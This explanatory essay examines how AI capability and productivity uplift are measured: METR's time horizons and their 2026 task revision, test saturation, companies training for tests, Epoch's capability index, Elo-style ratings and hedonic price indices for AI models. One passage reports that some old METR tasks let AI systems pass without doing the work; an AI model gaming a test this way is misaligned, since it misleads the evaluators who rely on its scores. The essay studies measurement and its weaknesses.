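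Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the uplift in value from the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the square-root formula from METR's examples gives √8, or 2.83. Kwa found that the result stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2. If extra code were worth little, researchers would produce eight times as much only if coding had become enormously faster, which would also free time for other work.

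The value of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa's best guess is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The elasticity of 0.25 from Demirer and colleagues holds human effort at the later stages fixed, whereas Kwa's model lets researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. The figure therefore can't be applied directly to Kwa's model, where it would implausibly mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend almost no time coding. Kwa's assumption is more realistic over years, but it requires researchers to judge well where to spend their time.

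### Measuring uplift without a no-AI baseline

Both time-based measures need the hours that tasks take without AI. If nobody will work without it, workers or an AI judge have to guess those hours. Many new tasks have never been done by hand. The list of old tasks is also lost unless someone recorded it before AI arrived. Using a comparison group from a year earlier, as Demirer and colleagues did, helps only for a while. Their comparison for agents adopted in 2025 comes from 2024, when many developers already used autocomplete or chatbots, so it partly measures the gain from replacing one kind of AI with another.

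METR has proposed several other designs. More people might agree to work without AI if trials were short, intensive and better paid. Experimenters could also assign the tasks so that developers couldn't withhold any, but this would measure uplift only on the assigned tasks and miss the benefit people get from changing what they do. Experimenters could instead give some developers AI for all their work and others none, and let each group choose its own tasks. Comparing the value of what the groups produced would come closest to measuring the uplift in value, but this design would need more participants for the same precision, and the people who rely most on AI would be the least likely to join.

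As a milder intervention, Cunningham suggests making AI slightly slower or more annoying to use, for example by adding a five-minute chore to each task. The tasks people then drop are the ones that were barely worth doing. By varying the delay, researchers could trace part of the demand curve and see how much of the apparent time saving comes from Cadillac tasks. For surveys, METR suggests asking managers about their staff. When a survey asks people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI, METR also suggests actually taking it away from some of them for a month.

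Researchers can also study how people's tasks change. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) uses 28 months of public code to examine which programming languages developers work in after adopting Claude Code, rather than how fast they finish a fixed task.

If everyone uses AI, researchers can still compare better models with worse ones. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (November 2026) reports the finding in its title and criticises earlier field experiments for comparing only access to AI with no access. Researchers could in principle multiply the results of comparisons between successive models to estimate the uplift over no AI. This would be a chained index, with fresh tasks in each link and the same risk of drift.

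## Replacing tests that have become too easy

Researchers who test AI on its own also need fresh tasks, because the best systems eventually pass nearly all the old ones. A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, scores can't distinguish a good system from an extremely good one if both get 100%, or a bad system from a terrible one if both get 0%. We can compare systems only while their scores fall between these extremes, and AI improves so fast that they don't stay there long.

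A test becomes less informative well before anyone scores 100%. Suppose an improvement multiplies a system's odds of passing each question by 1.5. On a test with 200 questions, a system that scored 50% would now score 60%, or 20 more correct answers. A system that scored 98% would now score 98.7%, or about one more correct answer, which is hard to distinguish from luck. Also, if the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a system that answers every question correctly scores only 98%.

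Testers can keep a saturated test, which can still show whether a new system has got worse but shows almost nothing about progress among the best systems. They can replace it and start a new series, losing the comparison with earlier systems. Or they can run some systems on both tests and use the results to link the two series, as statisticians do when they price an old and a new basket in the same month. If a system scores 100 on the old scale and 120 on the new one, testers multiply later scores by 100/120 to convert them to the old scale. This works only if other systems would give about the same ratio.

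Replacing tests also becomes more expensive as AI improves. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that the $100,000 cost of GPQA, the set of science questions, shocked many academics in 2024. Timing people on long tasks costs even more. At $100 an hour, four attempts at a task cost $200 if each takes half an hour and $12,000 if each takes 30 hours.

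### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people between a second and 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no usable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took during quality checks. Each AI system attempts every task several times, and software marks each attempt pass or fail.

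METR then fits a curve for each system:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the system passes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR also reports the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, which is one hour in this example. With a shallower curve (β = 0.5), the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes, though the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours.

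A time horizon measures how difficult a task AI can do, not how long AI works on it. AI usually finishes much faster than people. The human times used to measure difficulty are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, so a regular employee would often be quicker.

A time horizon has no ceiling, so saturation is harder to notice than on a test where scores stop at 100%. When a system passes nearly every task, the formula still gives an answer, but that answer increasingly depends on the shape of the curve beyond the longest tasks.

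### METR's January 2026 revision

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which was becoming too short. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and others let AI systems pass without doing the work.

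| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| AI systems with estimates | 33 | 14 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (partly from old estimates) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The added long tasks made the estimates for strong systems more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the share of long tasks with measured human times fell from 43% to 16%. The intervals do not account for errors in human times, so part of this gain in precision depends on task lengths that nobody had measured.

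The doubling time since 2023 is a fifth shorter on the new tasks, because the estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that for a later version fell from 8.5 to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the estimates doubled 5.7 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. About four-fifths of that difference comes from the lower estimate for the first GPT-4, which was almost three years old by then.

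The long-run doubling time stayed the same partly because METR used the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both trends, which fixed the early end of the line. Lowering the estimates for the GPT-4 models also hardly changes the long-run slope, because those models fall near the middle of the series. It makes the post-2023 trend steeper because they fall at its start.

These changes vary too much between systems for a single ratio to convert one series to the other. Suppose a later system has a horizon of 1,000 minutes on the new tasks. That is 645 minutes on the old scale if we link the series through GPT-5, but 903 if we link them through Opus 4.5. METR did not rescale the results and provides both series on its page.

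METR changed its testing software at the same time, but measured the effect of that change separately by running five systems on the old tasks with both programs. The new software alone lowered the horizon of OpenAI's o3 from 94 minutes to 78. Adding the new tasks raised it to 121 minutes. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to chance, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It says this is a natural result of adding tasks without "rigid selection criteria".

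The old tasks had already shown the recent rate of progress that some readers took as news when the tasks were revised. *METR Time Horizons* reported that METR's estimates of progress had "gotten a lot faster" and put the current rate at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 110 days, and the old tasks gave 109 days for systems released since 2024. Comparing METR's original doubling time of seven months with the new 131 days also mixes two changes, the later start of the trend and the revision of the tasks. Starting the trend in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165, and only the remaining drop comes from the revision.

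### What happened as the new tasks filled up

Within weeks, AI was close to passing most of the new tasks too. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and the top of the interval is more than twice as long as any task in the set.

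A modelling note that METR published that month shows how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depended on the analysis:

| Choice | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for errors in human times | about 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out published tasks and correct for errors | about 5 hours 20 minutes |

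In the second row, oddly, better results on short tasks make the horizon shorter. AI sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve. A shallow curve also falls slowly across the long tasks, which are too few to correct it. If the easy failures disappear, the curve gets steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

METR had just corrected an error of its own that also made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The adjustment for human times is the most uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in such a list are probably overestimated, which would make the best systems look better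 than they are. METR could not rule out any correction from zero to 60%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 AI systems in October. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to do it, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both GPT-4 models fall in this range, where a small change in results can change the estimated horizon a lot. That may be why their estimates fell so much in January, which made the post-2023 trend steeper.

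The doubling time is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. Changing the tasks had already changed the post-2023 doubling time by 21%, more than any of these adjustments did.

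In May 2026, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI's designs useful.

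Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way on longer tasks. It could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. METR's usual formula would not reveal either change, because it applies the same relationship between human time and difficulty to tasks of every length.

### Choosing tasks because AI fails them

Someone replacing a saturated test naturally looks for tasks that current systems fail. Writing for METR, a main author of the original time horizon paper acknowledges that METR staff mostly make tasks that AI cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. This keeps a test useful for longer, but it affects the results in two ways.

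When testers replace easy tasks with ones a current model fails, its score on the new tasks starts too low, and some of the later rise is not progress. METR found that, on tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always passed a third, always failed a third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a tester tries GPT-5 once on each task and keeps only the ones it fails. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, the tester keeps all the tasks it always fails and half of the mixed ones. GPT-5 starts at 0% because of how the tasks were chosen, but on a second try it would score about 17% without having improved. Another model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would probably score even higher.

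Choosing tasks that AI is likely to manage soon also makes progress look faster than it is across all work. Such a test leaves out both the tasks AI can already do, where there is little left to gain, and those it will not be able to do for another ten years, so it measures AI where it is improving fastest. The test works for comparing the next few systems, but its trend cannot show how quickly AI is taking over work as a whole.

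### Training for the test

The other selection effect comes from AI companies. They train AI heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever scored well. They could use any task that software can mark. The same METR author says that to avoid any overestimate of real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones companies train on, which is hard.

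Suppose a job consists of 100 kinds of task, a test covers ten of them, and AI passes half the tasks of every kind. The developer then trains on tasks like those in the test, which raises the pass rate to 90% on the ten kinds tested but only to 55% on the other 90. The test score is now 90%, but AI can do only 58.5% of the job.

Training for a test biases results in the opposite direction from ordinary substitution bias. When shoppers respond to price changes, a fixed basket misses part of their gain. Developers who train for a test are responding to the task list itself, so the test overstates the gain in capability. More frequent updates reduce substitution bias, but updating a published test may only give developers a new target.

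The most direct check is to compare published tasks with secret ones of the same kind and difficulty. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and for most systems leaving them out changes the time horizon by 5–10%, sometimes upwards. Opus 4.6 was the exception, with a drop of 40%. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. METR uses five of these tasks, all of them public. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one that Opus 4.5 had always failed, and improved greatly on three others.

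METR concluded that these suspicious-looking scores were probably legitimate. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Neither rules out training on similar tasks. The best evidence that the scores are legitimate is that Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other tasks that involve making code or a model perform better. If they are legitimate, Opus 4.6 has a real skill at this kind of work, but a handful of tasks that happened to need it added almost five hours to the estimate for software work in general.

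If several tests by different makers show similar gains, training for any one test is a less likely explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found that progress had sped up on several measures since reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared in 2024. But these measures depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Agreement among such tests does not rule out that training favours tasks that are easy to mark.

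Companies' records of their own work are further from the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from test scores with those that OpenAI and Google measured internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap this large is a good reason not to apply test horizons directly to real jobs. Real work is messier and would give shorter horizons even if companies did not train for the tests, so the gap does not show how much training contributed. Growth rates are more useful, since a constant difference in messiness would not affect them. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. We would expect this if companies were training for tests, but AI may also improve more slowly at messy work.

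### How to revise a test

1. **Write down the rule for admitting tasks before seeing how AI does on them.** The rule should name the work to sample from, the number of tasks of each length, and how many people must complete a task before its human time counts as measured. If testers want tasks that AI fails, they should say which systems they used to choose them, and test those systems again before publishing any scores.
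2. **Keep most of the new tasks secret and publish a few of the same kind.** A growing gap between the two sets of scores is then an early sign of training for the test.
3. **Run old and new tasks side by side, on weak systems as well as strong ones.** This has to start early, because companies withdraw old models. METR tested an early GPT-4 model and o1-preview on its new tasks with the old software before they became unavailable. Any change of software needs its own comparison.
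4. **Work out the link between the series through several systems.** If they give very different ratios, as GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 did, it is better to leave the series separate than to publish a joined one that depends on which system the testers picked. Statistical models can link many tests at once, but they also need systems that have taken more than one of them.
5. **Publish both series under different names, and give the base period with every growth rate.** METR labels its two series clearly, but people still mix them up. Newsroom America wrote in November that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original headline figure was seven months, and four is roughly the post-2023 figure from the January revision.

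## Combining many tests into one capability scale

Researchers can put the results of dozens of tests on one scale, using more than one AI system to link the tests. A conversion between METR's two series would rely on a single system. The best-known combined scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), on which Epoch AI gives each AI model a single score. The method comes from *item response theory*, which specialists in educational testing developed to compare students who had sat different exams.

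### How the index works

Examiners use item response theory to estimate the ability of every student and the difficulty of every question at the same time. Epoch AI treats a whole test as if it were one question, because many test makers publish only overall scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. For example, σ(−1) is 27%, σ(0) is 50%, σ(1) is 73% and σ(2) is 88%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should therefore score 50%.

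The slope shows how sharply a test separates models. To go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points. On WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35. A steep test can distinguish between similar models, but only over a narrow range of ECI scores.

Suppose three models have taken two tests between them:

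| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

If both tests have a slope of 1, model B is 2 units above model A, because their scores of 88% and 50% are σ(2) and σ(0). Model C is 2 units above model B, because their scores on the new test are σ(1) and σ(−1). So model C is about 4 units above model A, even though no test was given to both. But if the new test has a slope of 2, the same scores put model C only 1 unit above model B, and about 3 above model A.

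These four scores are not enough to determine which slope is right, but scores from a fourth model that has taken both tests can help. Suppose it scores 73% on the old test, which puts it 1 unit below model B. On the new test it should score 12% if the slope is 1 and 5% if the slope is 2. On a 100-question test, the choice between the two slopes therefore depends on only seven questions answered by a weak model.

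In practice a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. For the first version of its scale, Epoch AI used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%.

Only differences between C and D matter, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. So would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to choose reference points for the scale, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. It first gave one old test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. It now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. No point on the scale corresponds to zero capability, so these numbers do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

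A new result can change every estimate, so a model's score may move even if nobody has tested it again, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns. Price statisticians have the same difficulty when they compare many periods at once. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how Epoch AI would update the index once models score near the maximum on the current tests. Epoch AI's rough plan was to try to keep the two fixed points, though the *FAQ* allows for changing them.

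The index also has a task basket, though nobody chose its weights directly. Epoch AI acknowledges that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even with the same questions. The tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a model that is good at these scores higher than it would if the tests matched the work people do.

### Ratings against current rivals

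Chess players have a simpler scale. In the Elo system, the chance that player A beats player B, ignoring draws, is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, whether they are both beginners or both grandmasters. Websites such as LMArena rate AI models in a similar way, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The rating formula is the same as Epoch AI's, except that an opponent replaces the test and the slope is the same for every opponent.

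Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Elo differences have a real meaning within a game, because they can be converted to a measure of strength on which doubling your strength doubles your odds of winning against anyone. The ECI lacks this property because its tests have different slopes, so one extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by more on a steep test than on a shallow one.

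However, a rating compares a model only with its current rivals. If every model improved equally, none would win more often and their ratings would stay the same, even though their scores on a fixed set of tests would rise. A rating therefore has a moving baseline, and it can show long-term progress only if older models stay in the competition.

A high win rate can also make a small advantage look large. In one of Lewis's examples, Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can detect only differences of 50% or more will often hire Bob. Alice's "hiring rating" is much higher with the first employer, although her productivity is the same. An AI model may likewise win nearly every comparison because the judges can detect slight improvements.

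### Why distances depend on the curve

Lewis accepts that tests can usually show which of two models is better, but argues that they cannot show how much better. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* had already criticised people who look for speed-ups in plots of raw test scores. Lewis extends the criticism to scales that combine many tests, because distances on those scales depend on an assumed curve.

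For example, with the S-shaped curve and equal slopes, the steps between the three models above, from A to B and from B to C, are the same size. If capability instead rises in a straight line with the score, the first step is 38 percentage points and the second is 46, which is 21% larger. The order of the models is the same under both assumptions.

The data cannot show which curve is right. Epoch AI found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve. Lewis compares the choice of curve to the way testers define IQ. Many classical tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the gaps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal only by definition.

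Lewis considers this first problem fairly minor. Most reasonable curves would give a similar overall picture, and models' ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with their original ECI scores. The greater problem is that Epoch AI assumes the same curve for every test. Its formula can shift the curve left or right and stretch it, but can't change its shape. Mokken scaling, a less demanding method, drops this assumption but can only put the models in order.

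The tests also change with the models, because test makers choose tasks that suit current systems. In 2024, AI companies released the first reasoning models, and test makers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that the slopes of tests published since then are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests. The ECI also began to rise faster in 2024, and Lewis suspects that the change in tests explains part of the acceleration.

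Suppose model B came out a year after model A, and model C a year after that. Progress was steady at 2 units a year if the new test has a slope of 1, but it slowed from 2 units a year to 1 if the slope is 2. An analyst who assumes a slope of 1 when the true slope is 2 will miss the slowdown. Underestimating the slope can also make steady progress look like acceleration.

METR's time horizons also began to rise faster in 2024, which many people took as confirmation, but the ECI and the time horizons could share the same distortion. Lewis notes that METR's list combines very short, single-action tasks with longer tasks that have many steps. The longer tasks probably separate models more sharply. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 35% of ten-step tasks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes about 60%. Steady improvement could therefore look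 like acceleration once models reach the longer tasks.

This explanation fits the facts, but so does a real acceleration. A correctly fitted scale would account for the steeper tests, and Lewis calls the evidence for the alternative "far from conclusive". WeirdML, a less steep test, did not show the acceleration. That result matches what Lewis's explanation predicts, but it comes from only one test.

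School testers have long faced a similar problem. To measure children's progress over several years, they have to link easy tests for young children to hard ones for older children. Depending on the method they use, progress seems to speed up or slow down as the children get older. These testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of children, whereas the ECI has about 50 tests and 200 models, and most models have taken only a minority of the tests.

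Choosing a different unit has an even larger effect than changing the curve. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. Lewis observes that if each extra minute were an equal gain in capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the step is 1.3. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that one doubling corresponded to roughly 5 points on the index, so the same step would be 6 or 7 points, a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

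### What a shared scale can predict

The best reply to Lewis is that a scale can be useful without measuring "true" capability, as long as it predicts things people care about. A commenter on Lewis's post made this point about temperature. Gas thermometers and thermometers that rely on electrical conductivity agree only at the points where their makers force them to. Scientists choose among models by checking which predictions hold up, and they keep testing the assumptions.

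Epoch AI tested how well the index predicts METR's time horizons. It fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both measurements, then predicted the horizons of the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for the GPQA science questions alone and a median of 62% across 18 individual tests. This is a useful result for a scale that does not use human task times. But later models tend to have both higher capability and longer time horizons, which may account for part of the correlation.

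The market for AI models provides a better test of distances on a capability scale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used item response theory to build its own capability scale and combined it with weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, mostly to newer models from other companies.

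They explain the speed of this loss by a simple rule:

rate at which a model loses share = buyers' sensitivity to capability × growth in rivals' capability

For example, if each unit of capability adds 2 to the natural log of a model's market share and rivals gain 1.6 units in a year, the log of an unchanged model's share falls by 3.2, which is a 96% drop in share. On average across twelve kinds of use, the rule matched how fast models lost share, including in data Zhang and colleagues had not used to fit it.

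This prediction depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. Stretching the whole scale would not change the prediction, because buyers' sensitivity per unit would fall to match. But if a unit were worth far more to buyers at one end of the scale than at the other, the rule should fail. Its success suggests that distances were fairly consistent over the range that mattered to these buyers. About half of their classified use was programming, so the result may not hold for other customers.

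People who use such scales also know about many of the problems. Another commenter on Lewis's post wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with it. Epoch AI acknowledges that no single number can describe a model's capabilities, but chose to use one for simplicity. Without some way to link different tests, there would be no long series of scores. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a third-party summary, Anthropic used an ECI-type scale with internal tests added in its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

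Epoch AI's FAQ goes further and describes the scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Its early results do not fit that claim well. They suggested that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was perhaps twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Epoch AI suggested that there was too little data on the older models, or that people noticed the later step less because so many other models came out in between. Either may be true, but the scale's usefulness for prediction does not show that equal distances on it are equally impressive.

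METR partly avoids this problem by expressing capability in human working time. Nguyen and Fithian trace the idea to the Lexile Framework, which links a reader's ability to an outside measure of reading. People can understand a four-hour task more easily than a score of 150. But METR needs a human completion time for every task, whereas Epoch AI can add any test with scores between 0 and 100%.

### A price index that depends on distances

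*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much can depend on distances on a capability scale. It uses 21,024 list prices for AI models that produce text and code to measure how fast AI of a given quality has become cheaper. Zhu measured quality on a scale much like the ECI, fitted to 4,605 test scores. The correlation between the two scales was 0.93 across the 504 models on both.

A *matched-model index* compares each model's price with the price of the same model a month earlier, so a new model counts only from its second month on sale. This works well when sellers cut the prices of existing products, but AI companies often keep old prices unchanged and release a better model at a similar price. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to price software in the CPI, without adjusting for quality.

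A *hedonic index* takes account of the better model. Zhu fits the equation

log(price) = constant + β × capability + effect of the month

where β is how much the log price rises with each unit of capability. The month effects show how the price of a given capability changes. Zhu repeats the regression for overlapping periods of 13 months and joins the latest monthly change from each, as in a chained index. The change in any month is

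change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for) in both January and February. In February, a rival that is one unit more capable launches at the same price. The matched-model index does not change. If β is 0.5, the hedonic index falls by 0.25 in logs, or 22%, because average capability has risen by half a unit and the average price has stayed the same.

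From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in logs (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. The average list price rose by 0.07 in logs, so the whole decline in the hedonic index came from the higher capability of the models on sale.

Zhu then checked the ten tests that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Six looked suspect because models from different years did unusually well or badly on them for their estimated capability. This could happen if some models had trained on the answers, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu had planned a more direct check, comparing models from before and after each test's publication, but it could not work for seven of the ten tests because they were older than nearly all the models.

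Leaving out the six suspect tests hardly changed the ranking of the 496 models that Zhu could compare (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it changed the estimated fall in prices a lot. The table shows the annual fall in log prices, with 95% intervals, for three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

| How Zhu handled errors in capability | All ten linking tests | Without the six suspect tests |
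|---|---|---|
| Draw many plausible values for each model | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average of models that arrived in the same month | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Ignore the errors | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

The annual rate fell by 0.40 under the second method and by 0.51 under the third, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance. It fell by 0.17 under the first method, which Zhu had chosen in advance, but the interval runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so there may have been no change. The first method draws the plausible values without using price information, which makes β too small and reduces any effect of the scale on the result.

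The price index can change even when the ranking of models stays the same, because β, the rise in log price per unit of capability, depends on how far apart the models are on the scale. Suppose two models cost $5 and $10. β is 1.0 if the scale puts them 0.7 units apart, but 0.5 if it puts them 1.4 units apart in the same order. For an average capability gain of 1.5 units, the hedonic adjustment would be 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. In Zhu's data, when errors were ignored, leaving out the suspect tests cut the typical β from 1.00 to 0.48 but hardly changed the average gain in capability.

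The audit shows that agreement about the ranking is no evidence that the distances are right. Lewis's philosophical objection therefore also matters in practice, since an economist who needed a price index for AI could get a rate about half as high by leaving out a few tests. The audit does not show that the lower rates are correct. Zhu used its results to choose which tests to leave out, and with only four linking tests left, the connection between older and newer models may be worse.

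The price data are list prices, so they miss discounts, and Zhu had no spending weights for the whole period and counted every listing equally. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half the fall in the index. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in the first, February 2025, and GPT-5 mini and nano entered in the second, September 2025. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task, because some models use many more tokens than others. Zhu could not tell whether the cost per task had fallen, because the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

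An earlier version of the paper shows how easily a bad link between months can create a false trend. It included August 2026 and reported a fall of 0.73 a year. But August's prices came from live web pages, while those for earlier months came from archived ones. Only nine listings appeared in both July and August, out of 295 in July and 242 in August. The median price change for models priced in both months was zero. Zhu concluded that the index had measured the change of source, and ended the series in July.

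Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality on OpenRouter fell by about 70% a year (1.2 in logs) between 2024 and 2026. They agree with Zhu that new models account for the fall, while the prices of existing models barely moved. The two estimates differ in market, period and capability scale, so they are much better evidence that prices fell than of how much they fell.

### Order, rate of change and acceleration

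The safest claims to make from a combined scale are about which models are more capable, when their scores are far apart. Models with similar scores are harder to rank. On Epoch AI's original scale, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. Models also scored about 0.12 units higher on tests whose results AI companies publicise than on other tests. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it could change the order of the top models.

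The ranking also reflects average performance across tests. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Greg Burnham called this pattern "Claudiness". *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single score with four. By its estimates, AI had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning by mid-2026, but human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence, a difference that a single ranking would hide.

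Some claims about the gap between models require only that we can rank them by capability. We can say that one company is six months behind another if its best model has just reached the score that the other company's model reached six months ago. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change this. The lowest price of a model above a given capability level doesn't depend on distances along the scale either, but it does depend on the level chosen. In Zhu's data, the log of the lowest price fell by 0.46 a year for models above the January 2025 median and by 0.84 a year for models above the 75th percentile.

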